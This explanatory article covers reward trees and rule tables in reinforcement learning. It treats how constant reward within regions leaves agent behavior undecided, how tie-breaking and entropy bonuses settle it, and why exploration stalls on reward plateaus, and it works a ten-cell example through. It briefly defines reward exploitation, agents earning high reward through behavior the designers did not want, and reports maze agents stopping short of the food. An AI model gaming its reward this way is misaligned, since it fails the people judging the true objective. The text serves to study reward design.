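# Constant reward inside the regions of reward trees and rule tables, and the behavior it leaves undecided

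## Reward trees, rule tables and the agents trained on them

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error, using a number called the reward to measure success. A reward function is the rule that turns a situation and an action into that number. A reward tree is a reward function that uses a series of yes-or-no tests to sort situations and actions into a handful of regions, and gives one fixed reward throughout each region. A rule table works the same way, using a hand-written list of conditions with a fixed score for each combination. Both are easy to read, but they reward everything inside a region equally, so something other than the immediate reward has to determine what the program does there.

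### The terms of reinforcement learning

The agent is the program that learns. At each timestep, it observes the state of its environment, such as a vehicle's position and speed, and takes an action, such as pushing the throttle. The environment then moves to a new state and the agent receives a reward. Most reinforcement learning algorithms use this cycle (textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, 2026). The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state, and it can specify either a single action or a probability for each possible action. The resulting sequence of states and actions is a trajectory, and one run from a starting state to an end is an episode.

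An agent learns to collect a large total reward over time, which can mean passing up reward now for more later. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count. A reward that arrives *k* timesteps from now is multiplied by γ to the power *k*, so with γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that is ten timesteps away counts as about 0.35 today. The value of a state is the total discounted reward the agent can expect from that state onward. A state's value often differs from its reward. For example, a state with zero reward can have a high value if a state with a large reward is one step away.

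The agent usually starts with no information about how its environment responds or where the rewards are. It has to get this information through exploration, which means trying actions whose results it cannot yet predict.

An agent exploits a reward when it collects a high total through behavior that the people who set the reward did not want. This happens even when the learning algorithm works correctly, because the reward function differs from the true reward, which is the standard by which people ultimately judge the behavior.

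A reward that is constant over large regions can only partly determine which policy the agent ends up with. Students nevertheless learn early that the reward matters more than anything else. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), for example, states that the design of the reward function directly determines the agent's policy.

### How a reward tree pays

Bewley and Lecue (2022), in *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*, introduced the form of reward tree that most later work builds on. Each test, or split, checks whether a single feature *d*, a number that describes the state or the action, is at least a threshold *c*. The answer leads to another test or to a leaf, which has a fixed reward. Because every test uses only one feature, each leaf is a box with sides parallel to the feature axes. Some boxes are open on one or more sides,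 and a leaf covers a feature's whole range if no test on the way to it uses that feature.

A reward tree for a landing drone might use its height and its speed of descent. The first test is whether the height is at least 10 meters. If it is, the drone is in leaf A, where the reward per timestep is 1. If not, the second test is whether the drone is descending at 2 meters per second or more. If it is, the drone is in leaf B, where the reward is −4. Otherwise it is in leaf C, where the reward is 3. On a chart of height against speed, the first split is a straight line across the whole chart at 10 meters, and the second divides only the part below that height.

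Suppose the drone flies for six timesteps, with these heights and speeds: 14 meters at 5 meters per second, 11 at 4, 8 at 3, 5 at 1.5, 4 at 1, and 3 at 1. The first two timesteps fall in A, the third in B and the last three in C.

| Leaf | Region | Reward per timestep | Timesteps spent there | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Height of 10 m or more | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| B | Below 10 m, descending at 2 m/s or more | −4 | 1 | −4 |
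| C | Below 10 m, descending at less than 2 m/s | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Total | | | 6 | 7 |

The numbers of timesteps in the fourth column are the trajectory's leaf counts. If *r* stands for the reward of a leaf *l* and *n* for the leaf count, the total reward is

G = Σ *r*ₗ × *n*ₗ, summed over all leaves.

Nothing else about the flight affects the sum, so a drone that sinks at 1.9 meters per second from a height of 9 meters earns the same 3 as one that hovers at 1 meter.

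The formula holds for the undiscounted total. When γ is below 1, the order of the visits also matters. At γ = 0.9 the flight above totals about 4.6, and the same six timesteps in another order would give a different total. Bewley and Lecue define a trajectory's score as the undiscounted sum of its rewards but trained their agents with a mild discount, γ = 0.99.

### Rule tables

The table above, without its last two columns, is a rule table. Any reward tree can be written as one, because the path to a leaf is a set of conditions joined by "and", and leaves with the same reward are alternatives joined by "or".

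Rules can also be translated into a tree. For a small maze called FoodLava, Bewley and Lecue hand-wrote a reward that is 1 if the horizontal and vertical positions are both at least 8 (the food), −1 if the horizontal position is 3 or less (the lava), and 0 otherwise. A tree needs three tests to reproduce it, namely whether the horizontal position is 3 or less, whether it is at least 8, and whether the vertical position is at least 8. The tree has four leaves for three rules because the zero-reward area is L-shaped and takes two boxes to cover. This area is a reward plateau, a set of states and actions that all receive the same reward. A plateau can be larger than any single leaf.

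The conditions in a rule table do not have to involve physical quantities. For example, a checklist for grading a language model's answers has the same form if it assigns a fixed score to each combination of requirements an answer can meet.

Many ordinary reward functions, unlike reward trees and rule tables, have no regions of constant reward. For example, a reward that subtracts the distance to a goal increases with each step toward the goal, so it can guide the agent from any position.

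### Preference labels and the case for readable rewards

People find it hard to write down a good reward function, but they can often recognize good behavior. Much recent work therefore has people compare trajectories and fits a reward function to their answers. A preference label is a judgment that one of two trajectories is better. In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026), the label is 1 if the first of two trajectory segments is preferable and 0 otherwise, and either a person or a proxy may supply it. *Reward Learning with Trees* (Bewley, Lawry and colleagues, 2022) cites psychological experiments suggesting that people find relative judgments easier than absolute ones and make them more consistently, partly because they need not hold a fixed scale in memory.

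For testing, researchers often replace the person with an oracle, a program that gives preference labels according to a known true reward. An oracle costs less than paying people for labels, and it lets the researcher measure errors by comparing the learned reward with the true one. It is also more consistent than people, unless the researcher adds mistakes on purpose.

A learning algorithm then looks for a reward function under which the preferred trajectories tend to score higher. Most researchers have used a neural network for this, but it has so many interacting parameters that a person can understand little of it by inspection. Linear models, which add up features with fixed weights, are readable but can express little. Bewley, Lawry and Richards (2023), in *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour*, present trees as a compromise between the two.

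One reason to want a readable reward function is that people can check it. Bewley and colleagues point out that a learned reward function describes what people preferred and also determines what the agent will pursue, so someone who cannot read it can verify neither. With a tree, an engineer can follow the path from the first test to the leaf to see which conditions produced a given reward, then examine the trajectories that spent time in that leaf and the labels that people gave them. Kalra and Brown (2023), in *Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?*, add that a readable reward can be checked before anyone trains an agent on it, whereas the faults of a neural network's reward may become apparent only in the trained agent's behavior. They also prefer explaining the reward to explaining the policy, because an explained policy shows what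 triggers an action but not why the agent learned to take it.

*Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) states that a simpler reward function is easier to understand and diagnose but may lose the fine-grained feedback that an agent needs to learn efficiently. A reward tree gives no feedback on differences between cases that fall in the same leaf, because they all receive the same reward.

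### The experiments

Most of the direct evidence on learned reward trees comes from two research programs that published papers between 2021 and 2024. One began at the University of Bristol and the company Thales, and the other at the University of Utah. All their tasks are simulations, and most are small.

Bewley and Lecue used four environments. In Pendulum, the agent applies a turning force to swing a pendulum upright and keep it there for up to 200 timesteps. In LunarLander, the agent has 300 timesteps to land a craft gently on a pad, using a main and a side engine. It observes eight quantities, including position, velocity, tilt and whether each leg touches the ground. RoboCar is a four-wheeled car that must reach a goal while avoiding four obstacles. The car always starts at the same point, facing the same way, but the goal changes position between episodes. FoodLava, the maze from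 the rule-table example, measures 10 by 10 units and has two walls. The agent starts at a random position and chooses its horizontal and vertical velocity.

Each task had a hand-written reward, which served as the true reward. The 600 to 620 labels per task came from an oracle, from 62 survey participants in one experiment, or from one of the two researchers in another. The offline experiments used a fixed set of trajectories, recorded while another agent trained on the hand-written reward. In the online experiments, the agent produced the trajectories as it learned, and the tree changed during that learning. The agents learned with the soft actor-critic algorithm, which adds a bonus for keeping the choice of actions partly random.

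The aircraft tasks of Bewley and colleagues are more demanding. The agent flies a fast jet by setting pitch, roll, yaw and thrust about once a second, and a second jet serves as a reference. In Follow, the reference jet flies straight and level, opposite to the agent's initial course, and the agent has 20 timesteps to turn onto the same path and hold it. Chase also lasts 20 timesteps, but the reference jet moves erratically. The agent should stay 20 distance units away from it, keep it in the line of sight and remain above an altitude of 50. In Land, the agent approaches a runway over at most 25 timesteps, and the reference jet only marks the ideal landing position.

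The trees could split on any of 30 features, which the researchers chose with the help of aerospace engineers. They include distance, altitude, roll angle, g-force and thrust, as well as changes from one timestep to the next. All labels in these experiments came from oracles, 1,000 of them over 200 trajectories in the main runs. The oracle for Follow, for instance, used the reward

R = −(distance + 0.05 × closing speed + 10 × up error),

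where the up error is the angle between the two aircraft's upward axes. That function slopes everywhere, and a tree can only imitate the slope with steps. The other two oracles combine slopes with sudden penalties, such as a loss of 100 for every timestep below the safe altitude in Chase. The agent here is a planner. It uses a learned model of the aircraft's motion to predict where candidate sequences of ten actions would lead, takes the first action of the best sequence it finds, and then plans again.

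Kalra and Brown began with CartPole, in which the agent pushes a cart along a track to balance a pole. The true reward is another small rule table, which gives 1 if the cart is within 2.4 units of the center and the pole is within 12 degrees of upright, and 0 otherwise. Episodes lasted 200 timesteps even if the pole fell early. The agents trained and operated in two settings, one with the cart starting near the center and one with it starting at the edge of the permitted range. The second group of tasks uses grids in which every cell shows a picture of a handwritten digit, and the digit is the true reward for being there. The main versions are a 5-by-5 grid with the digits 0 to 3 and a 10-by-10 grid with the digits 0 to 9. The agent moves one cell at a time and goes in the chosen direction 80 percent of the time. The last tasks are two Atari games, Breakout, where a ball knocks out bricks,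 and Beam Rider, where the player shoots at enemy ships. The tree receives four consecutive frames of 84 by 84 pixels in these games and has no access to the score.

A threshold on a single pixel captures very little of such pictures, so Kalra and Brown let each test use a weighted sum of all the inputs. For the Atari games, they first pass the image through a layer of filters. With two features, a test on a weighted sum draws a slanted line, so the regions are not axis-aligned boxes. The tests are also gradual, each giving a probability of going left or right. Multiplying these probabilities along the path to a leaf gives the probability of reaching it.

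There are therefore two ways to compute a reward. The hard output is the reward of the most probable leaf, and it is constant within each region, as in an ordinary reward tree. The soft output is the average of all the leaves' rewards, weighted by the probability of reaching each leaf, and it can change continuously from one state to the next.

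## What a constant reward leaves undecided

Leaf counts determine the expected reward of a policy as well as the reward of a single trajectory. Two policies that spend the same expected time in every leaf earn the same expected reward, even if they behave quite differently within the leaves. How much behavior this leaves undecided depends on whether the agent can reach a leaf with higher reward.

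### Why equal leaf counts give equal rewards

A policy's state-action frequencies are the expected numbers of times it takes each action in each state, discounted in the same way as rewards. If η(*s*, *a*) stands for the frequency of action *a* in state *s*, the expected discounted reward, as *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) writes it, is

J = Σ η(*s*, *a*) × R(*s*, *a*), summed over all states and actions.

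*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that this splits the calculation into two steps. The policy and the environment alone determine the frequencies, and the reward then multiplies them.

In a reward tree, R has one value throughout a leaf, so all the terms that belong to a leaf share a factor:

J = Σ *r*ₗ × *N*ₗ, summed over all leaves,

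where *N*ₗ adds up the frequencies of every state-action pair in leaf *l*. This is the policy's expected leaf count, with later visits discounted. If two policies have the same expected leaf counts, they earn the same J. Changing the leaf rewards does not help, because it moves both totals by the same amount. Only a new split can separate them.

Counting dimensions shows roughly how much the tree leaves out. A table of frequencies has |S| × |A| entries, where |S| is the number of states and |A| the number of actions. Each state adds one equation, because the agent acts in a state exactly as often as it visits it. That leaves |S|(|A| − 1) free dimensions, as *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* proves. A tree with *m* leaves has *m* expected leaf counts, but at most *m* − 1 of them are independent because they always add up to the total discounted time, 1/(1 − γ). With 1,000 states and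 four actions, a policy has 3,000 free dimensions, and a nine-leaf tree fixes at most eight of them.

A few numbers can still distinguish many policies. *Lossless First-Action Menus for Linear-Reward Planning* (2026) treats expected feature totals, such as leaf counts, as a projection of the frequencies into a smaller space. It includes a two-step problem with a single feature. The first move sends the agent to one of several states, each twice as likely as the one before. There the agent chooses between an action with feature value 0 and one with feature value 1. With ten such states there are 1,024 deterministic policies, each with a different expected total. If the feature earns a positive reward, exactly one policy is optimal. So a large gap between 3,000 and eight does not by itself mean that the best policy is a matter of chance.

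### Ten cells in a row

An example shows where a constant reward leaves the agent's choice open and where it does not. The agent moves along a row of ten cells, numbered 1 to 10, and can go left, stay or go right at each step. If it walks into the wall at either end, it stays where it is. Arriving in cells 1 to 7 earns 0 and arriving in cells 8 to 10 earns 1, and staying counts as arriving again. The discount factor is 0.9. The designer wants the agent to go to cell 10 and remain there, but the reward tree has only one split, which tests whether the agent arrives in cell 8 or higher.

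(A reward for arriving somewhere can stand in for a reward on states and actions here because each action has a known result. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* warns that such a translation holds only for one particular set of environment dynamics.)

The frequencies in this example have 10 × 2 = 20 free dimensions, and the two-leaf tree fixes one number, the discounted time in the upper leaf. Yet seven of the ten cells have only one right move.

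| Cell | Reward on arrival | Value | Optimal actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5.31 | Right |
| 2 | 0 | 5.90 | Right |
| 3 | 0 | 6.56 | Right |
| 4 | 0 | 7.29 | Right |
| 5 | 0 | 8.10 | Right |
| 6 | 0 | 9.00 | Right |
| 7 | 0 | 10.00 | Right |
| 8 | 1 | 10.00 | Stay, right |
| 9 | 1 | 10.00 | Left, stay, right |
| 10 | 1 | 10.00 | Left, stay, right |

In cells 8 to 10 the agent can collect 1 at every timestep, so each of these cells is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ... = 10. Cell 7 is also worth 10, because one step right earns 1 immediately and the same rewards follow. Each cell further left delays the rewards by one timestep, which multiplies the value by 0.9, down to 5.31 in cell 1.

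The worth of an action is the reward on arrival plus 0.9 times the value of the cell the agent reaches. In cell 4, going right is worth 0.9 × 8.10 = 7.29, staying is worth 6.56, and going left is worth 5.90. All three actions give no immediate reward, so their worth differs only because they lead to cells of different value.

Cells 1 to 7 therefore form a reward plateau but not a value plateau, which is a set of states from which the best achievable future reward is also the same. Cells 8 to 10 form both, so neither the reward nor the value favors one of them over another. Cell 7 has the same value as those three, but an agent that stays there for a timestep loses that timestep's reward, so staying is worth 9.

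A better leaf thus gives the agent a reason to move toward it from every cell of a flat one, at least if the agent already knows the better leaf exists. The advantage of moving shrinks with distance. Going right beats staying by 1 in cell 7 and by 0.53 in cell 1. If the row had another forty cells on the left, the advantage in the leftmost one would be less than 0.01, and an agent whose value estimates are off by more than that could not reliably tell which action is better.

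In the upper leaf, cell 8 has two optimal actions and cells 9 and 10 have three each, which gives 2 × 3 × 3 = 18 deterministic optimal policies. Under all of them, an agent that starts in cell 1 reaches cell 8 after seven moves, and its moves after that depend on the policy.

| What the agent does after reaching cell 8 | Number of policies |
|---|---|
| Stays in cell 8 | 9 |
| Alternates between cells 8 and 9 | 3 |
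| Stays in cell 9 | 3 |
| Alternates between cells 9 and 10 | 1 |
| Stays in cell 10 | 2 |

Only two of the 18 deterministic optimal policies do what the designer wanted, and half never get past cell 8. Policies that choose at random among optimal actions are also optimal, so there are infinitely many optimal policies. In the long run, an agent that chooses evenly among the optimal actions in each cell spends 25 percent of its time in cell 8 and 37.5 percent in each of cells 9 and 10.

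### Other places where the choice is open

An agent is most often free once it has settled in the best leaf, but it can also be free in a poor leaf if it has no time to reach a better one. Suppose episodes in the ten-cell row start in cell 1 and last six timesteps. Cell 8 is seven moves away, so all 729 sequences of six actions earn 0. With one more timestep, only one of the 2,187 sequences earns any reward. Every fixed-length episode ends with a period when the agent may be too far from the next leaf for its actions to affect the reward. This period makes up a larger share of a short episode, such as the 20 to 25 timesteps of the aircraft tasks, than of a 200-timestep FoodLava episode.

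Routes to a better leaf can also tie. If a second row of ten cells with the same rewards ran beside the first, and the agent could change rows as it moved forward, it would have two choices for each of the seven moves from cell 1 to cell 8, which makes 128 equally fast routes. If one row ran along the edge of a cliff, a person would want the agent to use the other, but the tree has no split between the rows.

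Tied routes may carry different risks. Jhaveri, Wiltzer and colleagues (2025), in *Convergence Theorems for Entropy-Regularized and Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, give an example in which one action leads to a certain total of 2, while another gives an even chance of 4 or 0. Both are optimal because both have an expected total of 2. They remark that when several policies are optimal, any description of "the" optimal policy is ambiguous, except for its expected value.

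### Worst-case loss

A single number can express how badly this freedom might turn out. Worst-case loss is the shortfall in true reward of the worst policy among those that are optimal for the learned reward:

L = J\*(π\*) − min J\*(π), where π ranges over the policies that are optimal for the learned reward.

Here J\* is the expected discounted total under the true reward, and π\* is the policy that maximizes it. Expected reward is linear in the frequencies, so some deterministic policy is always among the worst, and the minimum can be found without searching the infinitely many random policies. In the ten-cell row, checking the 18 deterministic policies is enough.

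Suppose the true reward is 1 for arriving in cell 10 and 0 anywhere else. Starting from cell 1, the best policy goes straight to cell 10 and earns 4.30. The worst of the 18 policies stops in cell 8 and earns 0, so the worst-case loss is 4.30, all that the agent could have earned. If the true reward is instead 0.8 in cell 8, 0.9 in cell 9, 1 in cell 10 and 0 elsewhere, the best policy earns 5.16 and the worst earns 4.25, so the worst-case loss is 0.91, or about 18 percent of what the agent could have earned. The worst-case loss is zero if people are content with any of the three cells.

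If the best and worst policies both stay in the same leaf, their true rewards at each timestep differ by at most the spread of the true reward within that leaf, so the loss from that point on is at most the spread divided by 1 − γ. In the forgiving case, the spread is 0.2 and the limit is 2, while the actual loss for an agent that starts in cell 8 is 1.9. A discount factor of 0.99, which Bewley and Lecue used, raises the limit to 20. A small difference at each timestep can add up when an agent stays in a leaf for a long time.

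Taking the worst case is deliberately pessimistic, since nothing in ordinary training steers an agent toward the policy people would like least, but the pessimism is reasonable in some settings. *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2024) studies a designer who adjusts another party's rewards. Its main example is a network defender who plants fake computers to mislead an attacker. An optimistic designer assumes the other party breaks ties in the designer's favor, and a cautious one assumes the opposite. The traditional remedy is to alter the rewards slightly until one response is strictly best. Wu and colleagues show that this is sometimes impossible when the designer has a limited budget of rewards, even in quite ordinary problems.

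### What settles a tie

An agent always does something, so some part of the training process has to choose among tied policies. In the simplest programs, the order of the list of actions determines the choice. Suppose a program has calculated the values in the ten-cell row exactly and takes the first optimal action in its list. If the list reads "left, stay, right", the agent stops in cell 8, because staying is the first optimal action there. If the list reads "right, stay, left", the agent walks to cell 10 and stays there. Switching from the first order to the second raises the true reward from zero to the maximum.

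Programs that learn by gradual adjustment keep some of their starting tendencies. Müller and Cayci (2024) prove this in *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes* for an idealized version of the natural policy gradient, a method that several practical algorithms draw on. An action's probability grows at a rate proportional to its current probability multiplied by its advantage, which is how much better it is than the policy's average choice in that state. When only equally good actions remain, their advantages are zero and their probabilities stop changing. The program ends at the optimal policy closest to its starting policy, as measured by the difference between the two policies' action probabilities, averaged over the states that the final policy visits.

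The theorem gives very different results for the ten-cell row depending on the agent's initial action probabilities. If the agent starts by choosing evenly among its three actions, it ends up spending about 51 percent of its time in cell 10. If it starts with an 80 percent chance of going left, it ends up spending about 28 percent of its time there, and if it starts with an 80 percent chance of going right, about 88 percent. The reward, the algorithm and the amount of training are the same in all three cases.

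The agent learns while it is still making mistakes, so the even start does not lead to the even choice among optimal actions, which would give 37.5 percent. An agent in cell 8 that accidentally goes left falls back into cell 7, and an agent in cell 10 is less likely to end up there. Going right is therefore better while the agent still makes such mistakes, and the agent keeps the preference it learns then even after the reason for it is gone.

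The theorem assumes exact calculations and a separate set of probabilities for each state. Most agents instead use a neural network, whose weights affect many states at once, so what it learns in one state spreads to others. A network that has learned to go right in seven cells in a row may well go right in the next three, since no reward favors another action there. That would be lucky here, but if the designer had wanted the agent to stop in cell 8, the same habit would carry it past the target. Networks also never estimate values perfectly, so one of two tied actions will look slightly better, and the random initial weights help determine which.

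*Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2025) provides some evidence of how much the initial weights matter. It describes 100 networks trained on the same recorded behavior of an expert, differing only in their random seeds. The networks fell into ten groups that behaved differently in the environment. They imitated an expert and had no reward to maximize, so this is indirect evidence about reward trees, but it shows that identical training data need not produce identical behavior.

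### What an entropy bonus chooses

Soft actor-critic and many similar algorithms add a bonus for random choices, and this bonus also settles ties. The usual measure of randomness is entropy, which is zero when the agent always takes the same action and highest when it chooses evenly among all available actions. For any positive bonus, exactly one policy maximizes the reward and the bonus together. A designer might expect a very small bonus to make the agent choose evenly among the optimal actions. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the choice among the best actions as approximately uniform when the bonus approaches zero.

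Jhaveri and colleagues prove that the limit is generally a different policy. When the numbers of states and actions are finite, shrinking the bonus toward zero selects the optimal policy with the most discounted entropy over the whole future. The reason lies in how these algorithms turn values into probabilities. With a bonus of size τ, the probability of an action is proportional to

exp(Q(*s*, *a*)/τ),

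where Q is the action's worth, including future bonuses. For two tied actions, the rewards in Q cancel out and only the future bonuses differ. That difference shrinks in proportion to τ, but the formula divides it by τ again, so it never fades. An action that leads to states with many optimal choices keeps a higher probability than one that leads to states with few.

In the ten-cell row, the agent spends 51 percent of its time in cell 10, the same share as under natural policy gradient from an even start. In cell 8 it goes right 62 percent of the time, because cell 8 has only two optimal actions and cells 9 and 10 have three. The agent favors cell 10 over cell 8 because walking into the wall counts as a separate action from staying, even though it has the same effect, and not because of the designer's goal. Without that action in cell 10, the two ends of the leaf would mirror each other,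 and the agent would spend equal time in each.

The effect can be much stronger. In a test with three states and two actions, Jhaveri and colleagues found that in one state the agent came to take the same action almost every time, although the other was just as good. It varied its actions less there so that it could vary them more later. They can make the agent choose both actions equally often by calculating the values with a much smaller bonus than the one that governs its actions. Their proof that the ordinary method settles on a single policy covers only finite problems, not continuous tasks such as FoodLava or the aircraft simulations.

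Even without a bonus, learning can favor random policies. Hu, Ji and Telgarsky (2021), in *Actor-critic is implicitly biased towards high entropy optimal policies*, analyze a simple algorithm in which one component estimates the worth of actions and another adjusts the policy. They show that with high probability the policy stays within a fixed distance of the one that chooses evenly among optimal actions. This is consistent with the 51 percent result because the permitted distance is large. For three actions and a discount factor of 0.9 it is about 101, whereas the even policy and the 51 percent policy are less than 0.04 apart on the same scale. Their proof also requires an optimal policy that can get from any state to any other, so it does not cover the ten-cell row, where no optimal policy ever goes back below cell 8.

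### A leaf that was too tall

The problem occurred in Bewley and Lecue's 2022 offline experiment with oracle labels in the FoodLava maze. The learned tree had nine leaves, which reproduced the layout of the maze fairly well, with negative rewards in the lava and positive rewards around the food. But the leaf with the high reward extended too far vertically and included some of the space below the food.

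An agent that came up from below entered this leaf before it reached the food, and then had nothing to gain by continuing. Bewley and Lecue plotted the last ten trajectories of each of five agents and found that some ended just below the food. The space below the food earns nothing under the true reward, so stopping there permanently is equivalent to stopping in cell 8.

All five agents trained on the same learned reward, so differences between them came from chance during training. Differences between one agent's trajectories could also come from its random starting position and its partly random actions. The agents' final true reward was only slightly below that of the agent trained on the hand-written reward. The experiment covers one maze and one learned tree, so it does not establish how often agents stop short in general. It does show that agents sometimes use the freedom a leaf gives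 them in ways that lower their true reward.

In one of the online runs with oracle labels, the best leaf began at a horizontal position of 7.95 and a vertical position of 8.06, while the food begins at 8 in both directions. Only about 2 percent of the leaf's area lay outside the food. The agent was as free inside this leaf as in the one that was too tall, but almost everything it could do there was equally good under the true reward, because that reward is also constant throughout the food.

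### When the freedom is harmless

That comparison supports a reasonable defense of constant rewards, which is that people often do not care about differences within a region. A driver, for example, wants a car inside the parking space and does not care about the last few centimeters. The true reward in Kalra and Brown's CartPole task is likewise the same for every permitted position and tilt. If people are indifferent, a leaf with a constant reward describes their preferences correctly, and the worst-case loss inside it is zero. The agent can even use the freedom to save fuel or move smoothly without losing any reward.

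Another argument for constant reward is that a reward that slopes everywhere may favor the wrong behavior, even though it usually has one best behavior. In the ten-cell row, a designer could replace the flat leaf with a reward that rises from cell to cell up to a peak. The following losses are for an agent that starts in cell 1.

| Reward used in training | Where the agent settles | Loss if only cell 10 counts | Loss if any of cells 8 to 10 will do |
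|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in each of cells 8 to 10 | Anywhere in cells 8 to 10 | 0 to 4.30 | 0 |
| Rises to a peak in cell 10 | Cell 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Rises to a peak in cell 9 | Cell 9 | 4.30 | 0 |

If the peak is one cell off, the agent always loses everything. The flat reward has the same worst-case loss, but an agent trained on it may still end up in cell 10. A slope specifies what people prefer at every point, so adding one without evidence may only replace an unspecified preference with a wrong one.

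However, a fault that is certain to occur is easier to find than one that might not. If the reward peaks in cell 9, the first test of an agent trained on it would reveal the mistake. If the reward is flat, one agent might go to cell 10 in every test, while another trained on the same reward with different initial weights might stop in cell 8. Tests of the first agent would not show that the second could stop there.

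Which side is right depends on why the leaf is flat. The defense holds if people are indifferent throughout the leaf and its edges are in the right place. It fails if the edges are off, as in the oracle-labeled FoodLava run, or if the leaf is flat only because the tree has too few splits. The tree for the aircraft task Follow clearly has too few, since the true reward slopes everywhere. The loss there depends on how much the true reward varies within the leaf where the agent settles.

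Preference labels can distinguish these cases. If the tree is right, people will have no preference between two trajectories with the same leaf counts, and labels that allow ties can test this. In Bewley and Lecue's survey, participants gave ratings from 0 to 10, where 5 meant no preference. For the ten-cell row, the designer could show people one agent that stops in cell 8 and another that continues to cell 10. If most of them prefer the second, the flat leaf is a mistake, and the designer has found this out before training anything on it.

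## Why exploration stalls inside a leaf

An agent can also stop in a poor leaf because it never discovers a better one. In the ten-cell row, the values point toward the upper leaf from every cell, but an agent can work them out only after it finds that leaf. Until a new agent crosses a boundary, it earns the same reward whatever it does.

How much this slows the agent depends on its learning method, the size of the leaf and the rewards in the neighboring leaves.

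### Policy gradients

A policy gradient method runs the current policy for a batch of episodes, then adjusts the policy's parameters so that actions followed by high rewards become more likely. In REINFORCE, the simplest such method, each episode contributes the update

Σ ∇log π(*a*ₜ | *s*ₜ) × *G*ₜ, summed over all timesteps *t*.

Here ∇log π(*a*ₜ | *s*ₜ) is the direction of parameter change that makes the chosen action more likely, and *G*ₜ is the total reward from timestep *t* to the end of the episode.

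If every episode stays inside a leaf with reward *r*, *G*ₜ is *r* times the number of timesteps left, whatever the agent does. Making one action more likely makes the others less likely, and these changes average out to zero when the agent picks actions according to its own policy. Multiplying them all by the same *G*ₜ keeps the average at zero, so the expected update is zero.

If the leaf's reward is 0, every update is exactly zero and the policy doesn't change. If the reward is nonzero, such as 1 or −4, individual updates can still differ from zero, so each batch pushes the policy in a random direction and the policy drifts. Most programs subtract a baseline, an estimate of the total reward the agent usually gets, and the drift stops once that estimate is accurate. An entropy bonus keeps the policy changing, but only toward more random choices.

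An exploring agent will sometimes leave the leaf by accident, but rare departures have little effect on the expected update. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) proves this for policies with three possible outcomes. As one outcome comes to dominate, the size of the expected update is at most *C* × (1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability of that outcome and *C* is a constant that limits how strongly the parameters affect the outcomes. Equal-length episodes that never leave a leaf all earn the same total reward, so they count as a single outcome and the same reasoning applies. If an agent leaves in one episode in a thousand, the limit on its update is a hundredth of the limit for an agent that leaves in one in ten.

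The agent also has to see a departure to learn from it. With 50 episodes per batch and a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaving in each episode, about 95 percent of batches contain no departure.

Cho and Tran (2026), in *Intrinsic Reward Policy Optimization for Sparse-Reward Environments*, prove that as rewards become sparser, the expected update shrinks to zero for any policy that acts partly at random. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) analyzes a simplified language model that is rewarded only for the final outcome of a task with many steps. Beyond a certain task length, the initial update is exponentially small in the number of steps.

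An agent can also fall onto a plateau after learning something better. *Zero Collapse* (Kumar, Areyan Viqueira and Greenwald, 2026) shows this with an agent that bids in five simulated auctions per episode. Bids below 5 lose and earn nothing. Bids above 5 win but earn less the higher they are, so the most profitable bid is just above 5. The agents started by bidding around 10, so they won from the beginning. At the lowest learning rate shown for REINFORCE, all three runs improved briefly and then collapsed to almost zero reward. At one setting, an actor-critic method, which learns values as well as a policy, improved substantially in all three runs, then collapsed and stayed near zero for the rest of training.

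Kumar and colleagues attribute this to updates that go slightly too far. Such an update moves most bids below 5, after which almost every episode earns zero and nothing pushes the bids back up. A baseline steadies learning while the agent still wins sometimes, but it doesn't consistently push the bids back up once winning bids are rare. Limiting the size of each update kept REINFORCE at a high reward in every run over 1,000 rounds of training, but some actor-critic runs still collapsed.

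The auction's reward rises as the bid falls toward the threshold, which leads the agent to the edge of the drop. A good leaf in a reward tree has a constant reward, so it doesn't lead the agent toward an edge. The experiment is therefore better evidence that agents have trouble getting off a plateau than that they will often fall onto one.

### Value learning

Other algorithms estimate how much each action is worth and choose the action with the highest estimate. After each step they update the estimate with the rule

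Q(*s*, *a*) ← *r* + γ × max Q(*s*′, *a*′),

where *s*′ is the next state and the maximum is over the actions available there. If every step the agent has seen begins and ends in the same leaf, only one set of estimates satisfies this rule, namely

Q = *r*/(1 − γ)

for every state and action. With a reward of 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, all the estimates converge to 100. Every action then looks equally good, including any that would lead out of the leaf if the agent repeated it often enough.

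Until the estimates converge, the sign of the reward affects whether the agent explores. If all estimates start at zero and the reward is 1, they reach 63 after 100 rounds of updates and 99 after about 460. Actions that the agent tries more often get more updates. With a reward of 1, these actions soon look better than untried ones, so the agent repeats them, whereas a reward of −1 makes them look worse, so the agent tries something new. Adding the same number to every leaf's reward can therefore change whether the agent explores, even though it does not change which policy is best in episodes of fixed length.

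Bewley and colleagues made all rewards positive in the aircraft tasks Follow and Chase, and negative in Land. They call the choice arbitrary for the two fixed-length tasks. It does not affect their planner, which stores no value estimates, but it could hinder a value learner whose estimates start at zero. The effect is probably weaker with neural networks, because an update for one action also changes the estimates for others.

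In soft actor-critic, once all actions look equally good, only the entropy bonus influences the policy, so the agent acts as randomly as it can. This keeps it moving but gives it no direction.

Value learners that store past experience have an advantage over REINFORCE, which normally uses each episode for one update and then discards it. The soft actor-critic agent in RoboCar, the task of driving a car to a goal, stored its last 40,000 timesteps, or 200 episodes. It could learn many times from a single visit to a better leaf, but it still had to reach that leaf first.

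### Planning with the cross-entropy method

The planner in the aircraft experiments can find a better leaf without flying there, because its model of the aircraft's motion lets it calculate the reward of places it has never visited. It only has to evaluate a plan that leads to the leaf.

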